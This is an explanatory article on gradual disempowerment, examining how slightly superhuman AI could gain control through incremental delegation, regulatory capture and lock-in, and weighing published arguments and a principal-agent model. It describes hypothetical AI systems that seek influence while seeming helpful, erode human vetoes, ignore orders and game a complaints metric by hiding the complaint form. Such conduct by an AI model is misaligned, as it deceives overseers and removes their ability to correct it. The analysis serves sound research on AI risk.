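# How an AI Only Somewhat Smarter Than Humans Could Gain Control Through Gradual Delegation and Regulatory Capture

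## What the scenario claims, step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) could come to govern much of human life without seizing power, according to one family of arguments about its long-term risks. People and institutions would hand over decisions one at a time because AI makes each one better or more cheaply. The systems, or the companies that profit from them, would come to influence the public bodies that regulate them. By the time anyone wanted the decisions back, too much would be lost by reclaiming them. The broader process, a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, is called gradual disempowerment, after Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The idea reached mainstream news with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026).

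The scenario combines two older ideas. Incremental delegation means handing decisions to AI one at a time, judging each step on its own merits. Regulatory capture is when a regulated party repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

In this scenario, an AI gains control gradually, through steps that can each look like good management. There is no single day on which control changes hands. Most stories of AI takeover instead involve a system that suddenly leaps far ahead of people, perhaps deceives them for a while, and then outmanoeuvres them.

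### Four claims and an invented regulator

The scenario comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. People and institutions delegate decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide better or more cheaply.
2. They come to depend on the systems, and lose the staff and skill with which they used to decide for themselves.
3. The systems, or those who profit from them, shape the rules and the people who write the rules.
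4. Going back comes to cost more than any one decision-maker will pay.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because support for one does not carry over to the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about all long pathways to disaster in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it held, the whole chain would have about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

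An invented regulator, the Retail Finance Office, can show how the claims connect. Its 500 supervisors oversee 8,000 banks, insurers and lenders. It loosely resembles the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms and whose board commissioned a review of how AI will affect its field. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when working with an AI system. An operator uses the AI as a tool. A collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant level, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only watches outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits.

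The Office starts at the operator's end, where supervisors use AI to search and summarise the returns that firms send in. A pilot then shows that the system finds more mis-sold policies than the supervisors do, at a third of the cost, so the Office lets it recommend which firms to investigate. Two years later it drafts the letters and the information requests. The Office has good reasons to delegate. The firms have adopted AI too, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervision after the fact stops being a workable way to manage risk once firms let AI systems act on their own. Mills goes further and calls AI tools for detecting system-wide risks a necessity for the FCA, since some harms show up only across many firms at once. The first claim is the easiest of the four to accept, because a regulator that refused to delegate might fail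 at its job.

Mills also proposes that the FCA take AI to the consultant and approver levels but stop short of observer, so that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. Suppose the Office adopts this policy. Every morning a supervisor finds sixty prepared actions, each with its reasons attached, and nearly all of them are sound. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position will stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the evidence at hand contradicts it. Another is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, because older supervisors retire and their successors have never worked through a raw return. The Office keeps its formal authority (the right to decide), but real authority (effective control over what is decided) gradually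 shifts toward whoever has the information.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents this second step as a loop. An institution sees human judgment as a costly bottleneck and bypasses it. Each bypass leaves the institution less able to judge, which makes the next bypass look sensible. The loop is plausible, but a determined manager could break it. For example, the Office could give up some of the savings and require supervisors to work a tenth of all cases without help. Whether real institutions do this when budgets are tight is an empirical question.

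Next the Office has to write a rule on what firms must disclose about their own AI systems. It needs to know how such systems fail, but it is poorly placed to find out by itself. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. So the Office asks the companies that build the models, including the one that supplies its own AI system. That system condenses four thousand consultation responses, many of them drafted by AI, into a twelve-page summary. The final rule sets a testing standard that the supplier's product already meets.

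If the supervisors have come to share the industry's assumptions about what good testing looks like, this is cultural capture, even though no one has paid a bribe or made a threat. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely (rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources) and counts AI among the prime examples. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) emphasizes the information gap, because regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. These are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened. A regulator may also copy an industry standard because the standard is good.

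Then it emerges that a model shared by thirty insurers has overcharged older homeowners for a year, and that the Office's own system, built on the same model, missed it. The minister wants to remove the system. The head of the Office explains that only 180 of the original 500 supervisors remain, that firms now file continuous data no person can read, and that the rulebook sets deadlines only a machine can meet. Rebuilding would take three years, with the market largely unwatched in the meantime. The minister orders an upgrade instead. This is lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it would cause more disruption than any one decision-maker will accept.

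Mills reports that even the most sceptical people the review heard from believe AI cannot now be "switched off". People who think withdrawal is impossible will not prepare for it. But their opinion is about AI as a whole, and is little evidence of whether a single regulator could retire a single system.

### What "somewhat smarter" means

From here on, "somewhat smarter AI" means AI that outperforms skilled people at most mental work by about as much as an expert outperforms a layperson. It has no unexplained powers, so it cannot hypnotise a minister or invent a weapon overnight.

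How much smarter the AI is than humans determines what evidence is relevant. If it were boundlessly clever, we could suppose that it would find a way to do almost anything, and no historical record would bear on the question. An AI with only an expert's advantage would have to get its way through channels that lobbyists and consultants already use, whose history we can study. If the AI were no smarter than humans, the first claim would be much weaker, because low cost would be the only reason left to delegate to it.

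Expert firms already have several advantages over the bodies that regulate them. A large bank knows more about its own books than it files with the Office. It can put forty lawyers on a question to which the Office assigns two, and answer in a day what the Office will take a month to check. It can also bring back a failed proposal after the next election, when the official who blocked it has moved on. None of these advantages requires exceptional intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws a comparison with fossil-fuel companies, which in his account swayed their regulators without being cleverer than everyone else.

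AI also lets firms copy skilled labour. A bank that wants a hundred more lawyers must find, pay and train them, but once a developer has trained a system that does the work, running a hundred more copies takes only computing power, and each copy starts with everything the first one had learned. Regulators can run copies too, and this may be the best defence they have, but the Office then matches the firms only by delegating more of its own work. It will probably also buy from the same few suppliers. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could produce correlated behaviour and common points of failure across the financial system, which is what went wrong with the insurers.

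Sienicki and Sienicki hold that control can become inadequate even with AI systems that don't surpass humans in all cognitive domains, if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

As of late 2026, AI systems are better at coding than at judgment. Staff at the evaluation group METR considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

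### Three versions, and what each assumes about the AI's aims

The four claims don't specify who, if anyone, is trying to gain influence. There are three possible answers, and people arguing about the scenario often switch between them.

In capture by AI, a system with aims of its own influences its overseers. This version depends on the most conditions. It normally assumes misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. According to the report, the system also needs the ability to undermine control, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For slow capture, the aims must also last, because a system that influences a rule this year gains nothing unless it, or a successor with similar aims, is still there to benefit. Paul Christiano, an alignment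 researcher, has sketched how such aims might arise, with influence-seeking patterns spreading through training while every measured objective still looks fine.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even this assumes too much, and that a single AI with no misaligned final goal could end up in the same place. A human veto can delay or block almost any plan, good or bad. Suppose a system's objective is human welfare. Each time an official stops a beneficial action, that counts as a loss under the objective. Eroding the official's power to stop anything counts for almost nothing, because it hardly changes welfare as the objective measures it. Wearing down the veto is then the rational strategy. This result applies to an idealised agent that plans around its overseers. It shows that good final goals don't guarantee that an AI will leave the veto intact, but leaves open how closely real systems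 resemble such an agent.

In capture by companies, the firms that sell or use AI influence the overseers. This can happen whatever the AI's aims are, even if it does exactly what its owners want. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, gives an example in which people delegate more and more decisions to the same tools from the two leading AI companies, which increases the owners' influence. Making the AI more obedient would not prevent this kind of capture, because it would still obey the companies that are influencing the overseers.

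In unplanned drift, human influence shrinks through competition and convenience, without anyone seeking control. Kulveit and colleagues defend this version, in which those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement lose out to those who give in. It assumes that the pressure is strong and widespread, and that people who notice the trend fail to coordinate against it. It also assumes nothing about hidden aims.

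If the Office's disclosure rule turns out too weak, the drafting system may have steered the Office toward a threshold that exposes AI systems to less inspection. The supplier's experts may instead have argued for that threshold because it suited their product, or the Office may have chosen it because the existing data feeds couldn't support a stricter one. The rule's text would be the same in all three cases, so no one could tell from the text alone which explanation is true.

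The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a common distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight, and passive loss of control, which results from over-reliance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as causes of passive loss. Under this distinction, capture by AI counts as active loss and unplanned drift as passive loss. Capture by companies fits neither category well, because some people keep control throughout while the public loses it.

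### When dependence becomes permanent

Societies depend on many things they could not quickly do without, such as electricity, and no one calls this a catastrophe. Anyone making the fourth claim therefore has to specify exactly what people would lose and for how long.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that discussions of this kind rarely specify what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels, and one group may have it while another does not. People can also lose it without any AI gaining it, even when AI is far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best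 humans). The Office, for example, has lost control of pricing even if no AI is trying to take over the insurance market. It can still set the goal of fair insurance prices, but on Chin and colleagues' account, reaching a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the Office now senses the market only through a system with the same blind spot as the insurers.

Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger condition. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring that influence. They explicitly exclude dependence, temporary delegation and finite interruptions of control. Proving permanence would require explaining why recovery stays out of reach, not just showing that humanity had failed to recover by a particular date.

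By that standard, the Office is in trouble but far from lost. Its minister would not pay for three years of rebuilding, but a parliament might after a worse scandal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both extreme cost and impossibility in its definition, and much of the disagreement over the scenario concerns the gap between the two. For rescuing the Office to become impossible, the same process would have to spread to the institutions that could still do it. Legislators would need to rely on similar systems to tell them whether the regulator was failing, courts to judge its decisions, and voters to learn that there was anything to object to.

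## Published arguments for and against a slow loss of control

Nobody has observed a society gradually losing control to AI, so published arguments that it could happen are based on incentives, selection effects and analogies. Proponents disagree about whether the damage would require AI systems with their own aims or whether ordinary competition would be enough.

### Getting what people can measure

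Both views appear in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay in two halves. The first half has no scheming machine in it, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly, and poorly on goals they can't.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so the measurable goals pull further ahead.
3. Companies, police forces and legislatures already work toward measurable stand-ins for what people want, and they will turn machine learning loose on those stand-ins.
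4. Under enough pressure, each stand-in comes apart from the thing it stood for.
5. People can patch the stand-ins for a while, but eventually the patching becomes too hard for human reasoning and goes to the same kind of trial and error.
6. Therefore, human intentions stop deciding where society goes.

A police force can measure complaints and reported crime. Preventing crime lowers both numbers, but so does hiding failures and discouraging complaints, and Christiano expects a powerful enough search for lower numbers to settle on those methods. For companies the measure is profit, and he expects its pursuit to eventually include manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. No executive would have to order the capture. If a softer rule raises profit, a system searching for ways to raise profit can arrive at influencing the people who write the rule. This half of the essay therefore supports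 both capture by companies and unplanned drift.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Suppose the Retail Finance Office judges its AI by the number of customer complaints. Complaints fall, but a supervisor discovers that the system has moved the complaint form behind four menus. The Office adds a customer survey, and the system finds wording that makes customers feel looked after without getting their money back. The Office then audits refunds. Christiano grants that such repairs work for a while, but the essay gives no way to tell how long. Auditors will have AI too. Christiano answers that their tools will also come from trial and error on something measurable, which is a good reason to expect imperfect audits but doesn't establish that the errors grow faster than the corrections.

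During a slow loss of control, there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and the forces taking control from them would look a lot like corporate lobbying. Christiano expects informed people to disagree in good faith about whether the purposes AI systems were serving were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### Systems that look helpful

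The second half of the essay is about capture by AI. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because it would gain influence by doing the job well, so the score can't distinguish it from a system that just wants to do the job. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system seeking influence. Suppressing such systems requires overseers who understand more than the systems do, and once people automate the oversight, the overseeing systems come under the same selection pressure.

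Early on, these influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Christiano mentions sensible policy recommendations, which lead people to consult the adviser more widely. The danger comes later, once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, after which the systems would have no more reason to behave well. Humans could also lose control without a visible catastrophe. For example, an automated army might ignore a general's order, and the attempt to respond would run into the same problem, leaving the general with formal authority but no real authority.

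Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. One reason to expect it often is that many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. One reason to expect it less often is that training changes systems gradually, and an early system that is roughly doing the right thing may not be sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the number of goals a system could have is little evidence of which ones training reaches. A goal can also make a bit more influence useful without making it worthwhile to disempower anyone, just as wanting a pay rise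 doesn't lead most people to stage a coup.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, describes the same difficulty from the overseer's side. In the analogy, an eight-year-old with no trusted adult inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire a grown-up to run it, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can judge candidates only through an interview or work trial that the child designs. *High level hopes for AI alignment*, which quotes the analogy at length, adds that the child sees no résumés and can't check references, and that the fortune attracts applicants with all sorts of motives. Cotra sorts them into saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run; and schemers, who want the company. All of them can do well in the interview, so a less capable judge can't identify good motives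 from good performance.

Cotra's sycophants link the two halves of Christiano's essay, because a system that pleases its overseer can do harm without plotting to. But Cotra's analogy fits a somewhat smarter AI badly. The gap between such an AI and its overseers is more like the gap between a surgeon and a patient, and patients manage tolerably well with the help of medical licences, malpractice suits, second opinions and the surgeon's record. Cotra's story stipulates that the overseer has no equivalent safeguards. Whether people overseeing AI would have them is an open question, and the scenario's third claim is a reason for worry, because regulatory capture would weaken the bodies that issue the licences.

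### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues can do without influence-seeking systems altogether. They build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the fact that they can't run without human work and thought.
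3. If they come to need less human work and thought, both of these weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, cultures and states influence one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

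The argument depends mostly on the second half of claim two. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, by default the money goes elsewhere, and so does much of the influence over what the economy produces.

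Kulveit and colleagues see the same dependence in the state. A government that relies on taxes from its workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that relies on AI profits to resemble them. Armies and police forces consist of people who can refuse an order, and a ruler who antagonises the groups they come from risks a coup. Automated forces remove that risk, and good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. The law also depends on human officials, who use discretion. If AI systems draft and interpret most of it, citizens may need an AI to tell them what the law is.

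Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to press for rules that allow more of it, and each success gives them more money to do so. As a precedent, the paper cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. A remedy for one problem can also create another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, it meets people's basic needs but gains economic leverage over its citizens, who lose the leverage they once had over it. These arguments mainly support unplanned drift, with regulatory capture by companies as one cause.

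It is doubtful that weaker incentives would lead to lost control. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can apparently outlast some of the dependence that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. That is true, but it means no existing country tests their claim. They remark that the protection people get from being needed is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it, but for the same reason nobody knows how much protection it gives.

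Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route to a slow catastrophe. It proposes that smaller harms, of the sort people normally treat as matters of ethics or social policy, could accumulate until they cross a critical threshold, whereas writers on existential risk usually picture one decisive event. Its example, a "perfect storm", combines manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Each harm weakens the institutions that would have absorbed the next. This example ends in collapse, whereas society may well keep functioning in the one described by Kulveit and colleagues. It therefore bears mostly on the scenario's fourth claim, as a reason why a society might lack the strength to reverse course. The argument is weakest on the threshold,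 because societies have absorbed many simultaneous harms and a list of harms doesn't show where the breaking point lies. The example also isn't purely one of gradual drift, since several of the harms need an attacker.

### Why going back would be hard

In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't simply take back work they had delegated to AI. First, they would have nobody else to give it to. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, anyone who opts out alone is at a disadvantage, and getting everyone to opt out together may be very difficult. Second, people may not know whether things are going well. By the time they do, the AI systems may control the means by which people would have chosen a replacement.

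Christiano compares the systems to bad employees, except that there might be ten for every human. Asked what the result would look like, he describes a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

The first reason requires only lock-in, not a misaligned AI, so it can apply to all three versions of the scenario. It also fits the Retail Finance Office better than the second does, because the system there never resisted removal. The second reason requires systems with the goal of keeping their position, and it assumes that machines already do nearly all the thinking. It explains why people couldn't leave such a world, but not how they got there.

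Military force could play a part even in these peaceful-sounding stories. Christiano told Filan that by default AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered. A commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that the essay's wording misleads people into imagining a future without robot armies, when any army worth having by then would be robotic. If so, slow capture differs from violent takeover more in how long people fail to notice it than in how it ends.

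### People who fight back

All these accounts treat people as fairly passive, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this is a serious mistake. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both rely heavily on feedback, but Jedlička argues that they include only the kind that makes things worse and leave out the kind that slows a process down. In Jedlička's view, they also omit conflict, organised opposition and the fact that people interpret what is happening to them and act on it.

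English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, reflecting their quite different histories, so the "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is less likely to arrive everywhere by the same path. Jedlička also suggests that forecasting a loss of control could prevent it, through a "social singularity" in which people's expectation of very powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development before the AI exists.

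This criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly fair. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. But they say little about open conflict beyond suggesting that automated security forces would contain it. The criticism is less fair to Christiano, who isn't one of Jedlička's targets. Christiano's essay does predict populist movements, though poorly aimed ones, and it predicts that states that put on the brakes will fall behind economically and militarily.

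The historical examples also give reason to doubt that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If claim three in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is right, that need disappears, so resistance has to come while human labour still matters. Jedlička allows that resistance may strengthen the existing order if it comes too late or the authorities suppress it. He also accepts that lock-in is real, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest erupts. The objection therefore makes a smooth decline less likely, but its effect on the chance that humans end up disempowered is much harder to judge.

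### Advisers who could warn

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that there is pressure to delegate but questions why people would give in to it without realizing where it leads. If developers solve the technical problem of making an AI do what its user wants, he argues, people could ask their AI what would happen under a proposed way of running a company or a government. If the answer was that everyone would lose control, they would choose something else. His argument doesn't depend on public spirit, because shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their own power, and an honest AI adviser would help them do it.

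One of the paper's co-authors replied that he doubted leaders have the freedom this argument assumes, because chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally lead. Another participant offered a simple model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete, and each week the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, but only if its humans are sure to stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. Greenblatt answered that handing over decisions is fine, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

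The model assumes much of its result. Team B loses because the condition puts it at a disadvantage and the weaker team doesn't survive. Where the disadvantage is small, or where courts and regulators protect the weaker competitor, both teams may survive. The model does still identify what the two sides disagree about. David Duvenaud, another co-author, has made the same case at length to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, arguing that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI. A co-author in the online discussion was more tentative, and said the answer depends on whether problems of collective action get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Better diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also find cleverer ways to commit themselves in advance to not backing down.

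The same co-author imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have loyal human representatives. The representatives understand the danger, but other people in the city grow rich and eventually buy the forest.

When the Retail Finance Office adopted the system, an honest adviser might have warned its head that the Office would come to depend on it. The head might well have gone ahead anyway, because the mis-sold policies were an immediate problem and the head would still be running the Office afterwards. An honest warning removes ignorance, which is a large part of Christiano's story, but it doesn't change the incentives. Greenblatt's objection is strongest when the person asking the question is the one who would lose power. In regulatory capture, the people who lose are often members of the public who had no part in the decision.

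The objection also depends on the advisers being honest, which experiments would have to test. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, listed this first among three conditions under which the feedback loops look much weaker: AI systems don't lie egregiously, they don't receive strong legal rights before people can trust them, and no world war breaks out. Roger wasn't certain the first would hold, and estimated a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that AI systems capable of replacing humans would scheme against their developers. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions fully failing. For instance, businesses do much of their harm without outright lies, and competition can give AI systems decision-making power in practice even when they have no legal right to it.

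Roger also complained that the story lacks a concrete ending in which no human holds power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. This seems right about much of the literature, and it is a reason to take capture by companies more seriously than pure drift. But an outcome that leaves a few people in power could still be terrible. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, who sides with Greenblatt and Roger, calls the problem real but not existential by itself, because humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire seized the Earth and killed nearly everyone else.

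### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take about as long to have its effect. The gains from electric motors did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. When Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 applications used to make consequential decisions about people, such as those predicting crime or child maltreatment, most still used decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

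They also think people will stay in control without needing to approve every action. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, restrict what it can access and install automatic cut-offs. A firm that hands over too much control will have accidents, and that risk discourages firms from doing so. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and prospered, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence.

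The adoption figures are over two years old, and slow adoption is a weak argument against a slow loss of control, because a society could hand over its decisions across forty years as easily as across four. Slow adoption does, however, provide time to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's impacts can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies, and Narayanan may disagree less than the title of the original essay implies. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, his comments elsewhere seem to describe a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that could substitute for people in much of their work.

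The argument about control is stronger, but Narayanan and Kapoor make concessions. They accept that where humans must approve every decision, those humans either approve decisions without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so it does not address the claims about automated armies. They also contrast transport with social media, where competition pushed companies toward more aggressive recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. Car crashes are visible and easy to trace to a manufacturer, while the harms of social media are hard to trace to a product and researchers still argue about them.

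Regulatory capture looks much more like social media. If the Office sets its testing standard a little too low, nothing crashes, so nothing triggers the natural check. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, democratic backsliding and growing inequality among the serious risks of AI, and they regard Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms as closer to their own concerns than a sudden takeover is. But they don't expect these harms to cause an existential catastrophe.

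### A comfortable loss

Some people see little to fear in a peaceful loss of control that leaves everyone rich. Retirees live well without working, on savings, investments and pensions, and humans who owned the land and the companies could do the same in an economy run by machines. Wiblin put a version of this argument to Duvenaud, saying that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, and it is odd to describe them as economically disempowered.

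Kulveit and colleagues allow that a comfortable loss of control, which they call relative disempowerment, might bring fast growth, less crime and better public services. They still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. That is a value judgement that argument alone won't settle, since someone who cares only about how well people live, and not about self-government in itself, might accept this outcome.

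Retirees are a poor precedent for whether the comfort would last. Their pensions are safe because courts enforce the contracts and politicians fear older voters. But in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state needs neither people's taxes nor their cooperation. AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people couldn't afford them, even as the economy boomed. Many people also own almost nothing, and would depend from the start on the generosity of those who own more.

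Constitutional monarchs may be the most benign example of losing power, since they kept their palaces. One critic of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues argues that British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after Louis XVI had resisted his assembly and been executed. In the critic's view, this kind of peaceful handover depends on a violent one in a neighboring country, so it is closer to the traditional picture of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

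### What researchers said when asked

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) examined how likely specialists thought these scenarios were. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five were the two scenarios in Christiano's essay, takeover by a superintelligence, war, and misuse.

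War and misuse together received 26 per cent and "other" received 25 per cent. That leaves about 49 per cent for the superintelligence scenario and the two from Christiano combined, so the slow, measurable failure was one serious candidate among several. The figures are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely the slow route is overall. The scenarios also overlapped, and some "other" answers were variations on the named ones. The respondents had chosen to work on these risks, and they answered more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment".

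In the interview with Filan, Christiano estimated that alignment failures, fast and slow combined, make the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. One participant in the later discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at around 40 per cent. The same participant put the chance of a scheming AI taking over directly at 20 per cent, or 10 per cent once developers had taken precautions. These are one person's guesses, and the 40 per cent figure combines the outcomes that Roger and Greenblatt most want to distinguish.

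## Mathematical models of delegation and lost skill

Mathematical models can show whether sensible people making sensible choices could reach an outcome none of them wanted, and under what conditions, but they can't show that people will lose control to AI. Three models are relevant to the scenario's claims about delegation and dependence. One comes from 1990s economics and describes bosses and subordinates. The other two date from 2026 and track a person's skill as a machine takes over the work.

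### Why a boss stops checking

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue that formal authority often comes without real authority because the people lower down know more. For example, shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate those directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among several projects that they cannot at first tell apart. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent has the same favourite with probability α, and in the simplest version his favourite is worth nothing to her when their interests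 differ. She has full formal authority, so she can always overrule him.

If the principal knows the projects, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it is worth αB to her on average and a guess of her own would be worse than nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself, which rises more and more steeply as E grows. The agent gets his way when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. That is his real authority.

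Checking is worth less to her than it seems. When she informs herself she gains B, but with probability e the agent would have brought her a proposal worth αB anyway. The gain from a little more checking is therefore proportional to

(1 − αe)B

and she checks up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gained.

Suppose the agent is an AI system and α is 0.9, so that its proposals suit the principal nine times out of ten. Her gain from checking is 0.55B if the system knows the answer half the time, but only 0.145B if a better version knows it 95 per cent of the time. Her ability and formal authority are unchanged, but her incentive to check has fallen by about three-quarters.

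The effect on real authority depends on the cost of checking. If that cost is g(E) = BE²/2, the principal sets E equal to 1 − αe, and the system's real authority rises from about 0.23 to 0.81. Her own payoff, net of the cost of checking, also rises from 0.60B to 0.87B, so she is better off by her own standards even though she has lost control of most decisions. However, the share of decisions in which the system gets something she wouldn't have chosen rises from 2 to 8 per cent.

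This supports the scenario's first claim, because handing over real authority can be the right choice for the person who does it. Two of Aghion and Tirole's extensions strengthen the effect. A principal with more subordinates checks each of them less, and a principal in a hurry is more likely to approve without looking. Both apply to the supervisor at the Retail Finance Office who finds sixty prepared actions every morning. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI that supports managers' decisions: a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

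Another extension of Aghion and Tirole's model bears on whether delegation can be reversed. The agent may start a project without permission, and the principal can stop it later at a cost. In their example, the stakes are either low or high and the cost of stopping lies between the two, so the principal steps in only when the stakes are high. If dependence on the agent raised that cost above the high stakes, she would never step in, although she would still have the right to.

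The model fits AI imperfectly because much of it concerns the agent's motivation. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less effort, so the boss may gain by interfering less. An AI system presumably doesn't need that encouragement, but the people working beside it may. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an employer who wants a human to keep making an effort may rationally invest less in making the AI reliable.

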